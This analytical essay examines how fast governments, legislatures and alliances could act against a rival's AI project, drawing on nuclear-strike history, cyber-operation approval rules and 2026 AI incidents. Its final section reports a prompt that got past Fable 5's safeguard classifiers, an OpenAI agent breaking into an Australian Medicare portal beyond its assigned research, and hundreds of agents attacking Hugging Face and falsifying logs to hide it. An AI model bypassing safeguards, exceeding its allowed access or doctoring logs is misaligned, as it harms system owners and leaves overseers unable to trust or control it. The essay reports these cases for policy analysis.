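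The main statistical study is *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), which covers every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the programme had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. Prior violent conflict has a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same numbers, which confirms the computation but not the judgements about which plans were serious.

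Fuhrmann and Kreps also conclude that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation deters states from attacking nuclear programmes. The cases of Bush in 2007 and India in the 1980s seem to conflict with this, as does Fuhrmann's own later survey, which cites military consequences among the reasons why the United States did not bomb China or North Korea. The conflict may be partly because the data include attacks that governments planned but dropped. Fear of the consequences could strongly affect whether a government carries out an attack even if it has little effect on whether the government plans one.

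All three of the study's conditions hold between the United States and China today, if the Korean War counts as recent enough. They also held in 1963, when Washington considered an attack and decided against it. The study therefore gives some reason to expect that an American government would at least consider force against a Chinese AI project it found threatening enough. It doesn't measure how long such deliberations take.

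### Where the analogy fails

A reactor is large, takes years to build and has few other uses. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and occupies a narrow niche, whereas civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often do exactly the same thing. Inspectors would have to look into a rival's military and economic secrets to verify what it was building.

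Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what the model inside can do. Washington watched Chinese nuclear facilities for years and was still wrong about the material, the key plant and the date. With AI, it would have much less to observe and less time to correct its mistakes.

AI targets are also harder to identify. The Iraqi and Syrian efforts each depended on one facility, whereas an AI developer can spread its work over several data centres and keep copies of a trained model anywhere. According to Fuhrmann, some Iraqi nuclear plants escaped bombing in the 1991 Gulf War partly because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. Destroying chips could still set back a country that has trouble buying new ones, possibly for longer than the lead would last, but it would not remove a model that the developer had already trained.

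China has nuclear weapons, and this is the most important difference between attacking it and the earlier cases. Israel and the United States bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran when none of them had nuclear weapons. Leaders have occasionally considered attacks on nuclear-armed states, as the Soviet Union did against China in 1969, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 but missed. In the collection edited for RAND, James Fearon argues that even a state with a huge advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal, because AI would not give it a reliable way to destroy the other side's weapons first. If he is right, the past attacks are weak evidence about whether a government would bomb a Chinese laboratory. The American decisions not to attack in 1945 to 1949 and in 1964 are better guides, though the opponent did not yet have nuclear weapons in those cases either.

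This argument applies less to covert action. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that many possible attacks on an AI project, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, could stay hidden, which would make them harder to deter with threats of retaliation. A president who would never approve an air raid might approve a deniable operation. Stuxnet took years to prepare, but a government whose AI was very good at finding software flaws could presumably do the technical part faster. Finding someone to carry the software into an isolated network might still take as long as it did at Natanz.

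Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not the belief is correct. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have got, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage, however, thinks speed makes developers cut corners. The Chinese case gives Kreps's worry some support, since Kennedy was most interested in force when his government knew least about the programme. But a careful study that took more than a year calmed Washington, and a faster race would leave less time for one.

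## How much time do agencies, legislatures and allies add?

Much of Washington's deliberation over China's bomb in 1963 and 1964 consisted of departments asking one another for papers. A president who wanted to act against a foreign AI project would have to deal with the same departments, and might also want the backing of Congress or allies. Their procedures can be quick when everyone agrees. Delays usually come from disagreement, and each additional body can also refuse.

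### From working group to president

American presidents get much of their security advice through the National Security Council (NSC), which brings together the president, the vice president and the heads of the main departments. Every administration since 1989 has used the same three levels of committee beneath the NSC, according to the legal website Lawfare. Trump (2025) set out the current version in *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* on his first day back in office.

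A proposal normally starts in a policy coordination committee, where assistant secretaries from the departments concerned work out options, sometimes with a smaller working group's help. It then goes to the Deputies Committee, made up mostly of the departments' second-ranking officials, who check that the analysis is sound and the matter is ready for a decision. The department heads meet next, as the Principals Committee. They can settle the matter themselves if every voting member supports the same option or formally abstains, and nobody thinks the president needs to consider it. Otherwise it goes to the full NSC, which the president chairs.

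Trump's memorandum allows three business days for disputing the minutes of a meeting but sets no deadline for a decision. A department that dislikes a proposal can therefore delay it by asking for more analysis at each level, without openly opposing it.

The president can skip all of this. Kennedy worked with a handpicked group in 1962 and told his allies only after he had chosen the quarantine. In May 2025, officials told Axios that the committees slowed decisions and that the White House would cut the NSC's staff of 350 by about half (*Scoop*, 2025). An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration places dozens of National Security Council officials on leave* described a "complete reverse workflow", in which the president says what he wants and the staff get it done. The government issued an order on AI in June 2026 without any interagency review. Working this way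 probably speeds up decisions the president already wants to make, but it could lengthen recognition time because fewer people are left to warn him of dangers he has not thought about.

Lawyers usually work alongside the committees, so legal review need not add time. Four government lawyers secretly worked out the legal arguments for the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden while the military was still planning it. Legal review takes longer when departments disagree about which law applies, and the Justice Department may then have to settle the question.

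Telling Congress adds almost no time. For a covert action, the president must sign a written finding that the operation serves American foreign policy and national security, but in an emergency he can decide first and write it down within 48 hours. He must normally inform the intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight congressional leaders, and none of them can veto it. For open military action, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a report within 48 hours after American forces enter hostilities. The president must then withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves. President Barack Obama reported the bombing of Libya two days after it began in March 2011. He continued the operation past the 60-day limit without approval, arguing that it no longer amounted to "hostilities".

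### The hydrogen bomb

Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb shows how long American agencies can take when a rival has just caught up. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman gave his written order 155 days later, on 31 January 1950.

Establishing what had happened and announcing it took 25 days. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust on 3 September, experts agreed about two weeks later that it came from a bomb, and Truman told the public on 23 September. Scientists had secretly discussed a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", for years, but Truman apparently first heard of it in early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. By then the physicist Edward Teller was urging its rapid development, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, soon began pressing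 the president for a crash programme.

Most of the next 47 days went on expert advice. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, consulted its scientific advisers, who recommended against building the bomb at the end of October. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote in an addendum, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that the bomb's practical effect would be almost genocide. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build* recounts that the scientists also argued that a bomb able to destroy a whole city had little military use and would start a catastrophic arms race. The Joint Chiefs replied that the scientists had no business giving strategic advice, and that the Soviet Union would build the weapon anyway.

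The five commissioners were divided too. On 9 November, their chairman, Lilienthal, sent Truman their views in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) and noted that he had not given copies to the secretaries of state or defense. Truman had to bring the three men together himself, so on 19 November he made Lilienthal, Secretary of State Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson a special committee of the NSC.

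That committee lasted 73 days, nearly half of the total, but met as a full group only twice, on 22 December and on the last morning. Most of the time was therefore spent on waiting and on staff work between principals who disagreed. After the second meeting, the three went to see Truman, who approved their recommendation in about seven minutes. Truman had set no deadline. He seems to have had little doubt about the outcome, although he complained, according to History Today, of being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment".

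*This Day In History* mentions another spur, the discovery that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, was a Soviet spy. But Fuchs did not confess until 24 January, so the news can explain at most the last week.

The five months probably delayed the United States little. In his letter to Lilienthal (1950), in the *President's Secretary's Files*, Truman told the commission to find out whether such a weapon was technically feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Pentagon. They were still settling it later, when Foster, the acting secretary of defense, asked the special committee to re-examine the effort in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design only in early 1951, and the first full test followed in November 1952. An order in October 1949 would have brought that test forward by less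 than four months, and perhaps not at all. A government that already had a capable AI and a prepared operation would not have to wait for an invention, so each week of committee work would leave it one week less to act.

### Approving a cyberattack

American rules for cyber operations are probably the closest existing guide to how a government would approve sabotage of a foreign AI project. The White House issued its *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* (PPD-20) in October 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013. The policy required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to have "significant consequences", which included loss of life, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to foreign policy. Policy disputes over any operation went from a special working group to a committee of the departments, then to the deputies and finally to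 the principals.

PPD-20 also required consent from countries where an operation would have effects and from those hosting the American computers used to carry it out. It made exceptions for self-defence, military actions the president had approved and cases where he decided the need was great enough. In an emergency, the secretary of defense could act without waiting for the president, but only against an imminent threat or ongoing attack, and only if significant consequences were unlikely. Sabotaging a rival laboratory would meet neither condition.

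Corn (2021), in *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology*, writes that deliberations over cyber operations took "months to years" until 2018. Corn had been the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, which was waiting for the decisions. One cause of delay he cites was a dispute over whether a secret military cyber operation was a covert action, which by long-standing policy belonged to the CIA, or an ordinary military activity. In 2018, Congress passed a law classing such operations as military activities and complained that the executive branch had "squandered years in interagency deliberations".

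Operation Glowing Symphony, which attacked the Islamic State group's online propaganda in late 2016, is the best-documented single case. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) reports that at least one agency formally objected and that senior officials had to resolve the dispute. Cyber Command said in a review that this took so long that it could not carry out part of the operation as designed. Volz could not determine how long the delay lasted. Cyber Command called the approval process "lengthy and difficult" in a passage quoted in Al Arabiya's *US military declassified documents claim success in hacking ISIS* (2020).

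Former officials told Volz that the debate had been necessary. Destroying the group's accounts could cut off allied intelligence services that were reading them, and some of the servers were in friendly countries, so cabinet members argued about whether to tell Germany. Governments would face a similar choice with a foreign AI laboratory. An agency with secret access to its networks would learn how far the project had progressed, but would probably lose that access if it used it for sabotage.

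In August 2018, President Trump replaced PPD-20 with another classified directive, NSPM-13, which lets the president delegate defined powers to the secretary of defense for particular missions. Consultation with other agencies is still required, but the Pentagon runs it instead of the NSC. *New cyber authority could make all the difference in the world* (Pomerleau, 2018) quotes Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff as saying that under the old process "anyone could stop the process along the way". After the change, an agency that objected to an operation could no longer hold it up by doing nothing and had to persuade somebody to stop it.

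People involved agree that approval became faster. In WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*, a White House official called the new framework much quicker, and Corn notes that Cyber Command has acknowledged dozens of operations since. But most of these people had wanted the change, and the approval times are secret. Congress also settled the covert-action dispute in the same month, so the law, rather than the directive, may explain some of the gain. It is reasonable to believe that approval of routine operations became much faster, but nobody outside the government can say by how much.

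The faster route had drawbacks. MeriTalk reports that Congress did not see NSPM-13 for over a year. The State Department complained that the Pentagon could override it. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reports that the original rules also slowed operations down, because they largely stopped diplomats from informing the foreign countries whose infrastructure an operation would use. President Joe Biden's administration negotiated a revision from at least May to November 2022. The Pentagon kept most of its powers, but it had to send its plans to the White House well in advance, and other agencies got a formal way to raise disputes.

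The change would help much less with an attack on a major rival's AI project. In *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, Lin (2022) cites a Joint Staff officer who said that some decisions would always stay with the president. Lin argues that these should include operations with strategic effects, and sabotaging a Chinese laboratory would surely be one. Delegated powers could still save time earlier by letting the armed forces prepare. Cyber espionage, which PPD-20 left under existing rules, could also give an agency access to the laboratory's networks before the president had to decide anything.

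A recent memorandum removes even more levels of approval, for less dangerous targets. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) describes a programme that Trump approved on 12 August. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, can authorise a vetted company's operation in writing. The programme covers only foreign criminal groups, so an AI company could not use it to attack a competitor. The officials also may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

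### Three days in Congress, eight in Parliament

Legislatures can be very fast. The White House sent congressional leaders a draft authorisation of force the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both chambers passed a revised text on 14 September, three days after the attacks, by 98 votes to none in the Senate and 420 to one in the House of Representatives. President George W. Bush signed it on 18 September. The armed forces needed more than three weeks to get ready, and the first bombs fell on Afghanistan on 7 October.

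Bush's draft would have let him use force to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Even three days after the attacks had killed almost 3,000 people, Congress would not give him such a general licence for preventive action. Leaders of both parties removed it and limited the authorisation to those who had carried out or aided the attacks, or sheltered the people responsible. A request to attack a foreign AI project that had harmed nobody would be a request for the kind of preventive action that Congress declined to authorise.

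The British House of Commons acted almost as quickly in August 2013, when it refused to back military action in Syria. On 21 August, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron wanted to join American air strikes on the Syrian government and recalled Parliament from its summer break. On 29 August, eight days after the attack, his motion failed by 285 votes to 272. The motion would not have authorised an attack, because the government had promised a second vote before any British action. Cameron admitted to members that he could not be completely certain who was responsible, and many of them remembered the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons in 2003. An opposition amendment calling for compelling evidence also failed.

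No law obliged Cameron to hold the vote or obey it, but he accepted the result at once. Two days later, Obama announced he would ask Congress before striking. Neither chamber had voted when the United States and Russia agreed on 14 September to remove Syria's chemical weapons. In April 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria one week after another chemical attack, without asking Parliament first. Getting to a parliamentary vote therefore took about as long as May took to act without one, but the vote added the possibility of defeat.

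A public vote on action against an AI laboratory would also warn the target. With a week's notice, an AI developer could copy its model to several other places, whereas Syria could move some of its aircraft but not copy them.

### Thirty-two governments and no vote

The United States could act without its allies, but it might want their bases, intelligence or political support. NATO, its main military alliance, now has 32 members, and all must agree on every decision. The NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016) points out that this rule is a custom the members have followed since 1949 and is not in the founding treaty.

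NATO adopts a proposal without a formal vote if no member government states an objection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*. In the *silence procedure*, the secretary general or another chairman circulates a text with a deadline, and it takes effect if nobody objects by then. A government that objects "breaks silence", and the talks resume. This makes it easier for a reluctant government to give way, since it never has to say yes. Greece was plainly uncomfortable with going to war over Kosovo, but it knew its allies wanted to act and chose not to object.

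If each of the 32 governments had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, there would be a 48% chance that at least one would object. Real governments influence one another, and most give way under pressure, so the true figure would differ. But the calculation helps explain why diplomats spend so much time on talks before circulating a text, and why they often weaken it.

NATO made its fastest important decision on 12 September 2001, one day after the attacks on New York and Washington. Its ambassadors agreed to treat the attacks as an attack on every member, under Article 5 of the treaty, if it turned out that they had been directed from abroad. They confirmed this on 2 October, after an American briefing on the evidence, and on 4 October they approved eight kinds of help that Washington had asked for. NATO surveillance aircraft began patrolling American skies about a week later.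 But the war in Afghanistan began on 7 October as an American and British operation outside NATO's command, and the alliance took over the international force there only in August 2003. The allies could agree within a day partly because Article 5 lets each of them decide what action it thinks necessary, so the declaration committed nobody to anything in particular.

Kosovo better shows how NATO responds to a danger that has not reached any of its members. Serbian forces began a large campaign against Albanian separatists there in early March 1998. NATO issued a formal warning on 24 September and an order for air strikes on 13 October. The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, then agreed to withdraw some forces, and NATO suspended the order. After Serbian forces killed 45 Albanians in the village of Račak in January 1999, NATO's ambassadors took two weeks to authorise the secretary general,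 Javier Solana, to start bombing once peace talks had ended. The talks failed in March, and the bombing began on the 24th.

When the bombing began, the fighting had been going on for more than a year, and 162 days had passed since the first order for air strikes. Much of that time went to diplomacy that NATO wanted to try first, so the delay does not show how fast the alliance can act. Solana's authority was close to *predelegation*, in which leaders authorize someone in advance to act if stated conditions are met. It spared NATO another round of bargaining among 19 governments, three of which had joined less than two weeks before the bombing.

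Governments acted faster over Libya. Protests began in mid-February 2011, and Muammar Gaddafi's government soon fired on the protesters. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on 26 February. On 17 March, as Gaddafi's troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council voted ten to none to authorise force to protect civilians, with China, Russia, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining. Two days later, France attacked with aircraft and Britain and the United States with missiles, without waiting for NATO to settle its role. NATO agreed in stages to enforce the arms embargo, then to enforce the no-fly zone, and then to run the rest of the operation. It took sole command on 31 March.

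| Decision | Starting event | Time to approval | Time to first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hydrogen bomb | Soviet test, August 1949 | 155 days | 38 months to the first full test |
| US authorisation of force | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 3 days to the votes, 7 to signature | 26 days |
| British vote on Syria | Chemical attack, August 2013 | Refused after 8 days | None |
| NATO's Article 5 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 1 day provisionally, 21 to confirm | About four weeks |
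| NATO in Kosovo | Serbian campaign, March 1998 | About 7 months to the first order | Just over a year |
| Libya | Protests, mid-February 2011 | 30 days to the Security Council vote | 32 days, or 44 to NATO's sole command |

In the fast cases, an attack had already happened or troops were about to enter a city. A council would have no similar deadline for a foreign AI project unless its members accepted a forecast of when the project would become dangerous.

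### Ambassadors who know each other

The political scientist Heidi Hardt's book *Time to React* (2014) offers broader evidence of how long international organisations normally take than a few famous decisions can. She compiled response times for 61 peace operations between 1991 and 2009 by four regional organisations: the African Union, the European Union, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Organization of American States. She also interviewed 50 of their ambassadors.

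The African Union responded to crises fastest, in an average of 3.8 months, and the European Union slowest, in six, according to *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014), the Global Observatory's review of Hardt's book. The other two organisations fell in between. Money and military strength therefore did not make an organisation quick. According to the review, Hardt counted from a request by the host government or the UN until the operation began on the ground. The review also criticises her for covering only the decision and leaving out finding troops and equipment, so it is unclear how much of the 3.8 or six months is decision time.

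Hardt argues that ambassadors agree faster when they know and trust one another and can bargain off the record, in corridors and at dinner. Most African Union ambassadors regarded their colleagues as friends, and one described them as family. The European Union's committee, by contrast, did its work in many formal meetings, in a businesslike atmosphere. In one of her examples, from the OSCE, Serbia threatened to end the organisation's mission in Kosovo after the province declared independence in 2008. The Serbian ambassador had made friends with other women ambassadors at a regular lunch, and she argued with her own government until it let the mission continue.

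The interviews make this plausible, but the averages are weaker evidence for it. The reviewer points out that Hardt did not control for the kind of operation, and a handful of civilian advisers is much easier to approve than a large armed force. If the European Union took on more demanding missions, it could be slower for reasons unrelated to friendship. Quick approval also does not guarantee a useful operation, and the reviewer asks whether it is better to wait than to send African Union soldiers who lack rifles. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* deals with part of this problem by timing recognition, decision and implementation separately, using the 2014 Ebola outbreak as its example.

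For a government that feared a rival's AI, even 3.8 months would be more than half of a 6.5-month lead. Peace operations also usually have the host government's consent, which an attack on a laboratory would lack.

### What the extra time buys

Corn argues that "a decision delayed is a decision denied" when technology moves quickly. He accepts that doing nothing can be the right choice, but he wants an official to choose it deliberately and answer for it, rather than have a committee delay until it is too late to act. This is a fair criticism of the old cyber rules but a less convincing case for speed in general, because many of the objections that slowed operations, such as the risk of cutting off allied spies' sources of intelligence, concerned real harms that Cyber Command had less reason to notice.

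More time reduces errors only if somebody uses it to examine the right question, as Robert Johnson did with the Chinese bomb. The hydrogen bomb review also produced serious objections, but Truman had largely made up his mind, and the months of review changed little. A review of action against an AI project would be most useful if it tested whether the project was as advanced as the intelligence suggested and whether the action would stop it. Independent experts could probably do much of that in weeks if the government let them see the evidence.

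Approval by a legislature or an alliance makes an action more legitimate and commits more people to seeing it through. The Estonian association EATA's *Decision-making and leadership* lists this as one of the two main advantages of NATO's consensus rule, along with respect for each member's sovereignty. Libya partly supports this. The Security Council's vote made it easier for Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan to take part, and European air forces flew most of the later strikes. But about half of NATO's members sent no forces to the operation they had approved, and after 11 weeks some of those that did were running short of bombs.

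How much allies would help against an AI project depends on the method. A secret cyber operation needs few allies, and every government that learned of it could leak it. But a government cannot cut off a rival's supply of advanced chips without allies, because a Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the chips. A president might therefore get approval for sabotage within days but need months to agree on export controls with the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

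## How quickly have governments acted on frontier AI so far?

In June 2026, the American government forced one of the world's most capable AI models off the market three days after its release. Governments took months to respond to two other incidents that summer, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other people's computers. All three cases concerned American companies, so they are weak evidence about how long a government would need to act against a foreign company. But unlike the cases from earlier decades, which involved missiles, reactors and committees, these involve AI itself.

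### Three days to stop a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block replies that could help hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

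Researchers at Amazon found a prompt that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials and that a "frenzied process" inside the administration followed.

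The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that the shutdown was complete.

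If the Amazon researchers worked with the released model, recognition and decision together therefore took at most three days. Execution took about a day or less. According to Anthropic, the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release, so some government experts already knew the model when Amazon's report arrived.

### A letter that needed no committee

Much of the speed came from using an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export a particular item, without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, whereas the Anthropic order covered every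 foreign national in the world, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented.

When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. He said the Anthropic letter had no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). The usual committees therefore added no time, though officials in different departments may well have talked to one another during those three days.

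The government gave its reasons only later, and they do not fit together very well. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which is in another part of the department. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports the administration's account that Amazon had raised its concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Both accounts could be true, but three days is very little time for an independent assessment. Officials seem more likely to have reacted mainly to Amazon's report and to what they saw as Anthropic's dismissive response.

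Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, who could have contradicted it.

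Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was one of the models that passed both tests. If Anthropic's account is right, the order did little to keep this technique from attackers, because they could get the same help from a Chinese model that the Commerce Department could not shut down.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Neither provision settles whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Under the export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" it. A user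 of Fable 5 never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

According to the *Harvard Law Review*, it would be unconvincing for Commerce to reply that access amounts to a release because it makes distillation possible. The rules do not treat giving a program's compiled code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

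A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the legal question unsettled. Anthropic's willingness to obey first and argue afterwards mattered more for the timing test than the legal doubts did. A company that refused and asked a judge to suspend the order might have kept its model running for longer.

### Eighteen days to undo it

The government took six times as long to lift the order as to impose it. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

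Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had gone into making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

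On this evidence, the order was probably an overreaction. CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though this claim also comes from Anthropic. Customers went without the models for 19 days, but the order did no lasting damage. Officials can risk acting on thin evidence when they know they can reverse the decision. They could not reverse an air strike, or sabotage that a rival traced back to them.

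The order also changed the balance of power between the government and other developers. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers share advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government would get the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. DW reports that the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable.

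Early access could shorten recognition time, since officials would learn of a model before the public does. But the scheme covers only developers who take part, and Chinese developers have no reason to. Washington would learn how capable the leader's AI is but not how capable the follower's is, and it needs to know both.

### Twelve weeks before anybody told Canberra

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

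Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 am on 10 September. The email went to an address where the public can report security problems, and nobody noticed it that day.

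A security team found the email in a daily check the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff began checking the claim after the weekend, on Monday, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and another 29 to send the email, and the Australian government took the remaining nine to pass the news on. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

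Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, he explained that employees had treated the Medicare breach as a technical problem and wanted to talk to their technical counterparts. He said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and will report an incident before it fully understands it. As a result, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion, the week before, within 48 hours. If that figure holds up, most of the 83 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach were avoidable, and were due to a lack of monitoring and staff not knowing whom to tell rather than to the difficulty of the case.

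The political response was fairly quick once the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, knew about the breach. He revealed it in New York on 23 September, and on 10 November he accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. They include mandatory safety standards, a regulator that can impose penalties, compulsory incident reporting within a fixed time, and possibly a new crime of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. The government plans legislation for 2027. The police have not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty.

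Albanese called the breach minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. Ministers faced no emergency by the time they heard, so the seven weeks they spent on the review are a poor guide to how fast they could act in one. The first 12 weeks are more worrying, because nobody in the Australian government could have known during that time whether the incident was minor.

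### What Washington did after Hugging Face

Washington found out much sooner about the attack on Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents, which it was testing for hacking skills, were probably responsible. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Reuters reporting that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

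Officials reacted angrily. According to Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to let OpenAI blame "a bunch of agents" and insisted that companies are liable for what they build. But the broader official steps came more than two months after the disclosure, and the attack was only one of several reasons for them.

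On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On 29 September, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary accord on internal safety controls and outside audits. On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* reports that the task force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do.

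The task force first met in mid-October. It adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) in the conservative outlet RedState. Its remit also covers how companies report AI break-ins and how the government could respond better under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

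The 120 days end on 1 February 2027, 200 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That is about six and a half months, about as long as the usual estimate of the American lead over China. By then the government will have recommendations, but it will still have to decide whether to follow them.

Washington could have moved faster than this, since the June order had already shown that the administration could act in days when it wanted to. It was slow mostly because it saw no need to hurry. The attack was over, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to slow American companies down. Clayton, whose job is to examine the risks, told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

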